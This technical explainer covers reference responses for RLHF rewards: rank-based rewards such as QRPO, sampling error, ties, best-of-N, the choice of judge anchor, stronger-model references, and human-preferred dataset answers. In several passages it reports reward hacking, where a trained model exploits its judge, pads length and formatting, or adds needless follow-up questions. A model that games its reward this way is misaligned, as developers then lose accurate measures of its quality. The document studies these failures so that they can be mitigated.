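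Performance rose steadily with more reference samples when the training responses came from the starting model. But when they came from the dataset, whose answers a stronger model had written, performance improved little beyond one to three samples per prompt.

The standard error explains the difference. A typical starting-model response has a rank near 0.5, so one sample gives a standard error of 0.5. A strong response with a rank of 0.99 beats almost any sample, so one sample gives a standard error of 0.1. A response with a rank of 0.5 needs about 25 samples for the same precision.

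But with one sample, nearly every strong response gets the same score of 1. The policy then learns mainly to imitate the stronger model's answers, and little about which are best. One sample may therefore have been found to suffice more because the training responses were good than because the ranks were accurate.

The better source of responses also depended on beta. With a beta of 0.1, training on the starting model's own responses did better, even with relatively few reference samples. With a beta of 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the highest rewards overall, and the starting model's responses needed many reference samples to come close. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre warn that such a weak penalty suits narrow tasks but may damage abilities that the training data don't cover. For general-purpose models, they recommend several rounds of training with a larger beta.

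They also compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs: DPO; SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length; and REBEL, which fits differences between rewards. They trained 225 models with each method and selected the best on validation data. The first four rows of the table give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last row gives the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

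| Model and training data | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 32.7% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every row, using one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. These results show that ranks work well as rewards, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the ranks contributed, because the methods also use different training losses. Even REBEL, the method most similar to QRPO, learns from pairs of responses instead of single ones. QRPO and REBEL both showed less bias towards long answers than the other two methods. Since REBEL doesn't use ranks, that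 benefit probably comes from training on the reward model's scores without first converting them into preferences.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model of the same name, describes a larger application of QRPO, with ten reference samples per prompt and training responses from both the starting model and other models. The developers note that the method needs only an ordering of the samples, which people or a language-model judge could supply without a reward model. The successor model's report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes alignment with DPO followed by a self-distillation method instead of QRPO.

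### Errors in a fixed bank of samples

Matrenok and colleagues (2026) use the rank, which they call the win-rate reward, to train a policy to maximise the highest reward among k responses to each problem. With raw rewards, the best policy depends on its own unknown reward distribution, which the developer would have to work out separately for every prompt. Using ranks instead gives one solution for all prompts, which multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by a factor that depends only on the response's rank, k and beta.

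Before training, the starting model generated a bank of 30 responses per prompt. An output can equal or beat anywhere from 0 to 30 of them, so a table of 31 scores defines the whole transformation. On hard programming problems, policies trained with k above 1 improved slightly less on a single attempt but did better when allowed many attempts.

The same paper calculates how errors in the bank affect the scores. When k is 1, the score is the rank plus a constant, so it has the rank's standard error and no bias. With 30 samples, the standard error is 0.09 at a rank of 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.9. When k is 4, the score rises steeply near the top, because only the best of the four responses counts. With a beta of 0.1, the standard error is then 2.6 percent of the score's range at a rank of 0.5, but 18 percent at 0.9. Overestimating the rank also changes the score more than underestimating it does, so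 scores at a rank of 0.9 are too high by about 4 percent of the range on average.

The highest ranks are the hardest to tell apart. A response with a true rank of 0.99 has a 74 percent chance of equalling or beating all 30 samples, so it usually gets the same score as a response with a rank of 0.999. Since the bank stays the same throughout training, repeating the prompt doesn't average the error out. Matrenok and colleagues therefore suggest larger banks where the upper ranks matter most.

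A developer may want all the ranks for a prompt to be accurate at once. Balashankar and colleagues bound the largest error in rank over all possible responses. With 100 samples, the number they use, there is at least a 95 percent chance that no rank is off by more than 0.14. With 30 samples, that limit rises to 0.25.

### Ties

Ranks are uniform only if ties are negligible, which they aren't when the reward is the share of tests a program passes or a simple right or wrong. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, while both papers by Matrenok and colleagues count it as a full win. The choice can change which prompts training emphasises, as a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one shows:

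| Starting model's success rate | Wrong / right answer, ties as full wins | Wrong / right answer, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.05 / 0.55 |

If ties count as full wins, the score gap between a right and a wrong answer equals the prompt's success rate, so the training signal is weakest on the hardest prompts. If ties count as half wins, the gap is always 0.5.

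Ties also invalidate the formula for Z, which assumes uniform ranks. With a success rate of 10 percent and a beta of 0.1, the formula would require the policy to make wrong answers 3.7 times as likely and right answers ten times as likely. The probabilities would sum to about 4.3, so no policy can meet these targets. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre instead estimate how often each value occurs and calculate Z for each prompt. This makes the targets consistent but leaves the gaps in the table unchanged.

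The 2026 paper keeps the uniform formula for programs scored by the share of tests they pass, and Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. The approximation is worst on problems where all 30 samples fail every test, because another program that fails every test ties with all of them and gets the top rank of 1. Under GRPO, the group mean cancels this score if the whole group fails, but a method that trains on single responses would reinforce the failure.

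### Win rates and best-of-N

The average rank of a policy's outputs is its expected win rate against the starting model, as judged by the reward model. Training on ranks therefore maximises this win rate, subject to the KL penalty. Balashankar and colleagues extend the idea to best-of-N sampling, which keeps only the highest-scoring of N responses. The policy with the highest win rate for single responses may not have the highest for the best of four, so they apply a further function to the rank before training. The function exp(10q), where q is the rank, gives the most weight to the highest ranks. It raised the best-of-four win rate over the best competing method by up to 3 percentage points on helpfulness and 8 on summaries, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preference datasets.

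Best-of-N distillation aims to make the extra samples unnecessary by training a policy to write, in one attempt, what best-of-N sampling would have selected. A response of rank q wins the selection only if the other N − 1 samples all rank below it, so without ties its new probability is

N × π₀(y | x) × q^(N−1).

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out that this is also the best policy for a reward of log q with beta equal to 1/(N − 1). This reward drops sharply at low ranks and changes little among high ones. They estimated ranks from 16 samples in their first experiments, and later reduced the computation by using only two. In the two-sample version, an output that loses to both samples gets a reward of −log 16, and any other output gets 0. An output of median rank has a one-quarter chance of losing to both, so its average reward is −log 2, exactly the logarithm of its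 rank. Google used this version to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

Training on the rank without the logarithm gives a similar result when beta is small. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy resembles best-of-11 sampling, and both make a response of rank 0.84 about twice as likely. But in preliminary experiments with QRPO, the logarithm slightly reduced performance.

Whether best-of-N is a good target depends on whether the size of a win matters. Earlier theoretical work used average true reward as the measure and found best-of-N suboptimal and vulnerable to reward hacking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) used win rate instead and proved that best-of-N is optimal, given a suitable N and mild conditions on the models.

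### What equal ranks mean

Two outputs with a rank of 0.84 are equally unusual for the starting model, and in that sense they are equal improvements over it. But they may not be equally good, because the starting model's responses have an average rank of one half on every prompt, whether it handles the prompt well or badly.

Ranks are therefore a poor way to choose good responses from a pool of many prompts. Keeping every starting-model response with a rank above 0.7 retains 30 percent of the responses to each prompt, even when all of them are bad. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, just subtracting each prompt's mean score made this kind of selection worse, and ranking also discards any information in the spread of the prompt's scores.

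The two responses show equal improvement only if we count a win whenever the reward model scores a response above one of the starting model's. If we instead average the win probability over the starting model's responses, it is 0.70 for the answer about Australia and 0.62 for the limerick, because the rewards for limericks are closer together.

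## A stronger model's answer

Once an output beats every sample from the starting model, its rank can't rise further. To measure progress beyond that point, a developer can have a more capable model answer each training prompt and use its answer as the reference response.

Suppose the stronger model's answer to prompt A, the question about Australia's capital, has a reward of 7, and its limerick for prompt B has a reward of 1. Each reward is four standard deviations above the starting model's mean for that prompt. If rewards are normally distributed, the starting model would write a response this good only about once in 30,000 attempts, so a practical number of samples is unlikely to include one. The stronger model needs only one attempt per prompt, which is cheap. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, paid about 40 dollars for DeepSeek-V3's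 answers to 60,000 prompts.

With a higher reference, scores also continue to distinguish between outputs as they improve. Improving the answer about Australia from a reward of 6 to 8 hardly changes its rank and adds only 0.04 to its win probability against the starting model's mean. Against the stronger answer, it raises the win probability from 0.27 to 0.73. When the AI company Reflection trained its model Beam, scores against easy references were saturated from the start of training, and scores against answers from mid-sized models were saturated by the end, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

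### Starting far below the reference

The new outputs have rewards of 4 and −0.5, as before. Against the stronger answers, they score as follows:

| | Stronger answer | New output | Centred reward | Win probability | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 7 | 4 | −3 | 0.05 | −3.05 |
| Prompt B | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | −1.70 |

When the reference is a stronger model's answer, the improvement raises the win probability only slightly. Going from the starting model's mean reward to the new output's reward raises it by 0.03 on prompt A and 0.06 on prompt B. With the starting model's mean reward as the reference, the same improvements raise it by 0.23 and 0.12.

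The scores also aren't comparable across the two prompts. The centred reward is the output's lead over the starting model's mean minus the stronger model's lead over that mean, which is 1 − 4 on prompt A and 0.5 − 2 on prompt B. Both outputs are one standard deviation above the mean, yet the limerick's win probability is almost four times as high, mostly because the stronger model's lead is smaller on prompt B. If the stronger model were bad at limericks and wrote one with a reward of −1, the same output would have a win probability of 0.62.

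The gap affects training as well as measurement. At the starting model's mean, the slope of the win probability is 0.018 on prompt A and 0.105 on prompt B, so the same gain in reward counts about six times as much for limericks. Xu, Zuo and colleagues see an advantage in this kind of weighting when the policy is ahead of the reference, because the flat curve shifts training away from prompts the policy already wins and towards those where the two are close. When the policy is behind, the flat curve shifts training away from the prompts on which the policy has the most to learn. The log score avoids this, but it is almost the same as the raw reward when the policy is this far below the reference.

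GRPO partly restores the weak signal by dividing by each group's standard deviation. For example, three outputs for prompt A with rewards of 2, 3 and 4 have win probabilities of 0.007, 0.018 and 0.047 against the stronger answer. GRPO normalises these probabilities to −1.01, −0.35 and 1.36, whereas it would normalise the raw rewards to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The signal returns to full size, but it favours the best output more than the raw rewards would.

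But the division also enlarges the judge's errors. An error of 0.02 in the judge's stated probabilities hardly matters against the mean, where the outputs range from 0.27 to 0.73. Against the stronger model's answer, the same error is enough to swap the order of the first two outputs.

PPO has a different difficulty, because its critic has to predict a score that depends on a reference the policy is never given. Xu, Zuo and colleagues, who train against a fixed "ground-truth" answer for each prompt, tried two designs. In the first, the critic receives the reference and can predict the score more accurately, but it then evaluates each partial output as if the policy also had the reference. In the second, the critic doesn't receive the reference, so it can't distinguish a low score caused by a poor output from one caused by a strong reference. For this design, they trained an ordinary reward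 model to reproduce the judge's comparisons and used its scores for single responses as the critic's targets.

### When the judge only says win or lose

A judge that returns a bare verdict loses more information than one that returns a probability. If all the outputs in a GRPO group lose, they all get the same score, and the group teaches the policy nothing. The same happens if they all win. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the probability of this for a group of G outputs that each win with probability p:

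p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For groups of eight in which every output is as good as the new ones, the formula gives:

| | Win probability | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, mean as reference | 0.73 | 8% |
| Prompt A, stronger answer | 0.05 | 68% |
| Prompt B, mean as reference | 0.62 | 2% |
| Prompt B, stronger answer | 0.18 | 20% |

Larger groups would lower the share, but they require generating many more outputs. On prompt A, each group would need about 33 outputs to bring the share down from 68 to 20 percent.

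Graded scores waste less computation than binary ones because fewer groups of outputs all receive the same score. Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries, and compared a binary reward with one that combined several graded criteria. The outputs differed in score in 44 percent of groups with the graded reward and in only 6.5 percent with the binary one. Their experiment had no stronger-model reference, but a binary reward will often give every output in a group the same score whenever success is rare, including when the reference is hard to beat.

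### Middling anchors rank models best

The most direct evidence on how strong a reference should be comes from model evaluation. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard save money by comparing every model with a single anchor, often a very strong model, instead of comparing all pairs. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested whether a very strong model is a good anchor.

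The study used 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Of these prompts, 500 are difficult user queries, many about software or mathematics, and 250 ask for creative writing. Five language models each judged the answers of every pair of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in all, on a five-level scale from a clear loss to a clear win. From these verdicts, the researchers could work out how the models would have ranked if any one of the 22 had been the only anchor.

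They checked each of these rankings against two others, one from the same judge's comparisons of all pairs of models and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a correlation of 0.32 with the human ranking, so it ordered about 66 percent of pairs as people did. The best anchor for this purpose, Qwen3 32B, reached 0.58, or 79 percent of pairs. The other judges gave similar results:

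| Judge | o3 as anchor | Average anchor | Best anchor | All pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Results from an average anchor agreed with human judgments about as well as the full set of comparisons did, using a small fraction of the comparisons. The best anchors did better than the full set, but probably by luck, since the best of 22 noisy results will usually be one that chance has helped. o3 came last under all five judges, which is harder to attribute to chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge.

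Middling models make the best anchors, and the weakest and strongest make the worst, judged by how closely the resulting rankings correlate with the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation was 0.82 for o3, 0.83 for the weak Llama 4 Maverick and 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B. A second test with 11 models on AlpacaEval showed the same pattern, with the lowest correlation, 0.60, for Falcon 40B, an old and weak model.

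The human rankings support the weak end of the curve less clearly. With Llama 4 Maverick as the anchor, model rankings matched the human rankings slightly better than with the average anchor under three of the five judges. At the strong end, much of the evidence comes from o3 alone, so some peculiarity of its answers may have contributed to the result.

Saturation explains this, because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose provides little evidence about which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the anchor on the same prompt. With o3 as the anchor, 45 percent of comparisons were informative, compared with 61 percent for the best anchor, o3 Mini. The share reached 45 percent only because the verdicts were graded. With only wins, ties and losses, it could not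 have exceeded about a third, because all models would have scored the same on the other two thirds of the prompts.

A benchmark with fewer informative comparisons needs more prompts. To detect reliably that one model is ahead on 55 percent of the informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 of them. That takes about 1,000 prompts with the best anchor and 1,400 with o3. In practice, the average anchor's agreement with people reached that of the full comparison at around 600 prompts, while o3's stayed far below it even with more prompts.

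### From ranking models to training one

Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, and a training reward has a different purpose from a leaderboard. A leaderboard compares models by their average verdicts over many prompts, while training mostly compares several outputs for one prompt.

The argument about informative comparisons also applies to training, probably with more force. A reference that beats every output in a GRPO group is useless for that step. The outputs in a group come from one policy and usually differ less than the answers of 22 models, which makes identical verdicts more likely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that "mediocre" is relative to the models under comparison, and that a good anchor is close to them in ability. In training, a good anchor would therefore be close in ability to the current policy.

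The inverted U carries over only to scores that saturate. With an ordinary reward model and the plain centred reward, the policy learns the same thing from a reference that scores 7 as from one that scores 3, though the noise can differ in algorithms that have no baseline of their own. The log score loses little information about responses that fall below the reference, while a language-model judge that returns a verdict loses the most.

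The results for weak anchors may not carry over to training either. Flattened scores above a weak anchor don't help an evaluator, but in training, some flattening at high rewards can help against reward hacking.

Their method of checking an anchor does transfer. They used verdicts on ten prompts to estimate how informative each anchor would be on the full benchmark, and the correlation was above 0.86 when they used at least three models. Before training, a developer could similarly sample a few outputs for each of some prompts, judge them against each candidate reference, and count how often the verdicts within a prompt differ.

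### Length and style

A stronger model's answers are often longer and more elaborately formatted than the policy's, and judges tend to score both favorably. Suppose that 2 of the 7 points for the stronger answer about Australia come from its length and headings. On content alone, the new output would be 1 point behind and have a win probability of 0.27, but those 2 points lower it to 0.05. The policy can raise it back to 0.27 by adding length and headings worth 2 points, without improving the content.

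An ordinary reward model scores each response without seeing the reference, so the reference doesn't cause this bias. Padding earns the same 2 points whatever the reference is, and the reference only determines how much those points raise the win probability. When a judge reads both texts, the reference can also affect which qualities it rewards. For example, the judge may consider an answer without headings unfinished only because the reference has them. Judges also tend to prefer their own writing, so a reference written by the judge model can be even harder to beat.

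Response length can distort comparisons more than the choice of anchor does. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 20 models with human preferences. Replacing the single anchor with comparisons between all pairs of models raised the rank correlation from 81 to 85 percent, while keeping the anchor and adjusting for length raised it to 95 percent.

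Reflection's judge tended to score longer responses higher, so Reflection subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of Beam's final answer. It also used two more graders to reduce the reward for common tricks, such as ending with an unnecessary follow-up question or asking for clarification instead of answering.

The reference's length matters in another way when the reward is similarity to the reference. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU, which scores the word sequences a response shares with a reference, to predict which of two responses people had preferred. The prediction was right more than 72 percent of the time with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and 61 percent with references from a very small model. Choosing the longer response was right 65 percent of the time.

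References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, led to only 69.5 percent agreement with people, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, agreement fell as the difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). A developer who uses a stronger model's answers as references should therefore ask for answers about as long as the policy's own should be.

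### Preferences that run in circles

A judge that compares texts can have intransitive preferences, meaning that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An output's score then depends on which reference the developer chose, not only on how good that reference is.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference affects rankings. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval 20 times, using each model in turn as the reference. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Between any two rankings, 61 percent did on average.

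The averages over all prompts were inconsistent, though they contained no complete circles. GPT-4 Turbo won half its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If the averages were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would also have won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent.

Circles were more common on single prompts, which is the level at which training works. Their frequency depended on how similar the three models were:

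| Models compared | Prompts with intransitive verdicts |
|---|---|
| Three clearly different levels | 4.0% |
| Two similar models and a weaker one | 4.0% |
| Two similar models and a stronger one | 6.0% |
| Three similar models | 8.5% |

Two outputs from one policy are like the two similar models, so the last two rows compare a stronger reference with a closely matched one. The stronger reference reduces intransitive verdicts from 8.5 to 6 percent, but this gain is small next to the lost signal on prompt A, and each row comes from only one set of three models.

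The quality of the judge made a much bigger difference. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, between 21 and 23 percent of prompts had intransitive verdicts, whichever models it compared. Judging each pair in both orders made intransitive verdicts less common for GPT-4 Turbo. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made them more common, even though it reduced the bias towards one position.

Preferences can become circular when a judge weighs different qualities in different comparisons, and people seem to do this too. Reflection collected new human ratings of Beam every two weeks, along with preferences between Beam's answers and a reference. While Beam was weak, preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything the user had asked. As Beam improved, staying on topic became more important. A reference that is useful for detecting missing content may therefore be a poor one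 for detecting rambling.

Using several references makes the score depend less on any single comparison. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that counts an output's wins against a small set of answers from a fixed reference policy. The model scored 39.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 percent when the reward was the judge's stated probability that the output beat one answer from the current policy. Eight or sixteen references gave a substantial improvement, and 256 did no better or slightly worse, perhaps because so many answers from one model are largely redundant.

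### Training against stronger answers

The Beam report describes the clearest case of training against references of different strengths. Reflection took public prompts asking for advice or general knowledge and had several models write candidate references. For each prompt, it kept the first candidate, in a fixed order of priority, whose claims were checked and found accurate and up to date. It dropped the 2.6 percent of prompts for which no candidate passed. Checking several candidates is safer than relying on one model, because even a strong model sometimes gives a wrong answer, which would be too easy to beat.

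A judge then compared each of Beam's answers with the reference on nine qualities and chose one of five levels, which became a reward between 0 and 1 for GRPO. The order of the two texts was fixed for each prompt, so a preference for one position affected the whole group equally. Reflection had also tried scoring each answer on its own, but the rewards in a group then covered only about a quarter of the range. Rewards based on the strength of the judge's preference saturated during training, giving nearly full marks for tiny or non-existent differences.

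Reflection tracked Beam's progress in Elo points, a rating scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. In the first version of the training, Beam's rating peaked early and then collapsed as Beam exploited the judge. The second version had stronger references and a stronger judge, and the rating levelled off early. The third removed further ways of exploiting the judge, and the rating rose throughout. Beam finished at 1,044 points, against 1,000 for a rival model, GLM 5.2. Human raters comparing the two models preferred Beam's answers 56.3 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from a 44-point lead.

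This shows that training against strong references can work at scale, but not how much the references contributed, because the judge changed at the same time.

Shi and colleagues varied the source of the references but used them differently. Their judge compares two of the policy's own outputs, using the stronger model's answer as a guide. The outputs don't have to beat the reference, so a strong reference can't saturate the score. In a test with 11 judges, giving them GPT-4o's answers raised agreement with human preferences from 73.7 to 79.1 percent.

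They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the reference answers. The model then wrote five responses per prompt and judged all ten pairs itself, and they trained it with DPO on the best and worst response. They did this once with references from DeepSeek-V3 and once with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the resulting scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in percent:

| | DeepSeek-V3, AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V3, Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini, Arena-Hard |
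|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Then DPO, judge sees no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| Then DPO, judge sees the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

Showing the judge a reference helped in all four columns, even when the reference came from the weaker model. The final AlpacaEval score was 29 points higher with the stronger model's references, but 25 of those points were already present after fine-tuning. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were almost equal. Most of the stronger model's advantage therefore seems to have come from imitating its answers rather than from using them in judgements.

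### How strong is too strong

For win-or-lose verdicts, the formula for groups with no signal gives a rough limit on how far the reference's reward can be from the policy's usual reward. With groups of eight, at most 10 percent of groups have no signal if the win probability is between about 0.25 and 0.75, which corresponds to a reference within 1.1 reward points of the policy's usual output. At the start of training on prompt A, the usual reward is 3, so a mid-sized model's answer with a reward of 4 would be suitable, but the answer with a reward of 7 would not.

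Once the policy usually earns a reward of 6, the stronger model's answer, with a reward of 7, is within range and becomes the better reference. The policy now beats the mid-sized model's answer 88 percent of the time, and 36 percent of groups carry no signal, much as Reflection found with its own mid-sized references. A developer can reach that point sooner by fine-tuning the policy before reinforcement learning begins. For Beam, better fine-tuning raised the predicted win rate from 24 to 37 percent against the model that sets the Elo scale.

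The developer can replace the reference as the policy improves, or combine references of different strengths from the start. For example, an output compared with seven ordinary answers and one from a stronger model can score from 0 to 8, with one point for each answer it beats. The ordinary answers separate better outputs from worse ones early in training, and the stronger answer still leaves room to improve once the policy beats the ordinary ones.

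## The human-preferred response in the dataset, or a hand-written one

The response that annotators preferred can serve as the reference for each prompt in a preference dataset. Using it requires no sampling and no stronger model, and a person has judged it. Early RLHF projects also used human-written text to set the zero point of the reward, but they used its average reward over the whole dataset.

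### One constant for all prompts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a dataset of 123,169 posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote it. After training the reward model, they shifted its outputs so that these human-written summaries had an average reward of 0. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT, using answers that their contractors had written as demonstrations. For this step, neither project used responses that had won comparisons.

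*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces the summarisation work and describes the procedure. The reward model scores every human-written summary in the fine-tuning dataset, and the developer builds the average score into the model's last layer as a constant correction.

Shifting each model's rewards so that human-written summaries average 0 removes an arbitrary difference between training runs. The reproduction trained a reward model with 2.8 billion parameters four times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly varied (a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points), but the mean reward varied by 2.4 points, more than rewards typically varied within a single model.

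But subtracting a single constant doesn't remove the prompt offsets. Suppose the dataset's response to the question about Australia's capital (prompt A) has a reward of 2.5, and its limerick (prompt B) has a reward of 0. Their average is 1.25. Subtracting it lowers the rewards of the new outputs from 4 and −0.5 to 2.75 and −1.75, which are still 4.5 points apart. Adding 10 to every reward for prompt B would still reverse the order of the two new outputs.

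Most open-source PPO programs now also divide by a standard deviation, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). They take the mean and standard deviation from a calibration dataset and use the same values for every prompt, so this doesn't remove the prompt offsets either.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did set a zero point for each prompt. They wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their rewards, which is meaningless if each model has its own offset for each prompt. They therefore added a small penalty to the reward model's training loss, proportional to

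(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The penalty pulls the average reward of the two responses towards 0, so that average acts as the reference reward. Using the preferred response alone would set a higher standard, though only slightly higher.

### The better of two

A preference shows that a response beat one particular rival. If the rival was poor, the winner may be poor too.

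Suppose that both responses are independent samples from the starting model, that their rewards follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and that the annotator always picks the one with the higher reward. The two rewards differ by 2σ/√π on average. The better response lies half that distance above the midpoint of the pair, and the midpoint equals the model's mean on average, so the expected reward of the preferred response is

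mean + σ/√π ≈ mean + 0.56σ.

That is 3.56 on prompt A and −0.72 on prompt B, or about the 71st percentile of the starting model's responses. Even after the human judgement, the preferred response's reward varies almost as much as a random sample's, with a standard deviation of 0.83σ compared with σ. In a quarter of pairs, both responses are below the mean, so the preferred one is too.

Annotators also make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If every contractor is equally likely to pick the better response on every pair, that probability is about 84 percent, and the expected lead over the mean falls from 0.56σ to 0.38σ. Mistakes are probably more common on close pairs, where they matter less. If mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the same agreement rate gives a lead of about 0.46σ.

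A reference chosen from more responses sets a higher standard. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. If the ranking is right and the quality of the responses follows a single normal distribution, the best of nine is on average 1.49 standard deviations above the mean.

UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used preference datasets, has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. In the common version for preference training, the "chosen" response is the one with the highest score, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes. The best of four would be 1.03σ above the mean. But GPT-4 gave the scores, so the choice doesn't reflect human judgement. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), GPT-4 also often gave the chosen and rejected responses the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary.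 The same paper used a separately trained reward model to check which response was better in each pair in several datasets. Removing the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the dataset improved the trained policies on almost all benchmarks.

### Uneven references

The calculation above assumes that the responses come from the starting model, but most datasets mix sources. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines, and their training data contain 47 pairings of sources. The responses in UltraFeedback come from 17 language models. The preferred response may therefore be the better of two weak answers for one prompt and an answer from the best model in the collection for the next.

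In the example, the dataset's answer about Australia is half a standard deviation below the starting model's mean, and its limerick is two standard deviations above. The new outputs, which are each one standard deviation above the mean, then score as follows:

| | Dataset response | New output | Centred reward | Win probability | Win probability against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
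| Prompt B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The centred rewards differ by 2 points. Only 0.5 of this comes from the outputs, which beat the starting model's mean by 1 and 0.5 points, and the other 1.5 comes from the references. A developer who kept only outputs with a win probability above one half would keep the answer about Australia and discard the limerick, mainly because the dataset happened to contain a good limerick.

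These errors partly cancel when averaged over many prompts. Dataset responses can therefore be adequate references for measuring a policy's overall win rate, even when they are too uneven for comparing single outputs. Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written summaries to measure overall win rate in this way.

Human-written references aren't necessarily good. Annotators gave the top mark for overall quality to 23 percent of the human-written Reddit summaries, compared with 45 percent of those from the largest model trained on human feedback. After adjusting for length, they preferred that model's summaries to the human ones about 65 percent of the time. On a dataset of news articles, they preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary.

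The dataset's preferred responses may also add little because the starting model has already learned to imitate them. Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model for helpfulness on the preferred responses, as did Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. If the imitation works, a preferred response is roughly as good as a fresh sample from the starting model, and using it saves only the small amount of computation needed to generate that sample.

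### Old responses and new models

The responses in a dataset stay the same while models improve. The parts of HH-RLHF that Wang and colleagues used, for example, contain responses from a model that Anthropic had built by 2022.

Experiments with UltraFeedback show how far such responses can fall behind. While testing their method of training on ranks, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre fine-tuned two models directly on a dataset's chosen responses. If these responses were better than what the models already wrote, imitating them should have helped. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

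| Model | Before | After UltraFeedback | After Magpie-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 18.1% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.2–27.6% | 13.4% | 25.3% |

Fine-tuning on UltraFeedback roughly halved both win rates and lowered the average reward that ArmoRM, a separate reward model, gave to the models' answers on held-out prompts. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre describe the dataset's responses as significantly lower in quality than those of the models they started from. Most of the training methods they compared did best on UltraFeedback when the model's own responses replaced the dataset's.

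However, fine-tuning tests the responses only indirectly, because imitating 17 models with different styles may harm a policy even if each response is good. The Mistral model also got slightly worse on Magpie-Air, although a stronger model wrote that dataset's answers. The drop on UltraFeedback was much larger, so low response quality is probably part of the explanation.

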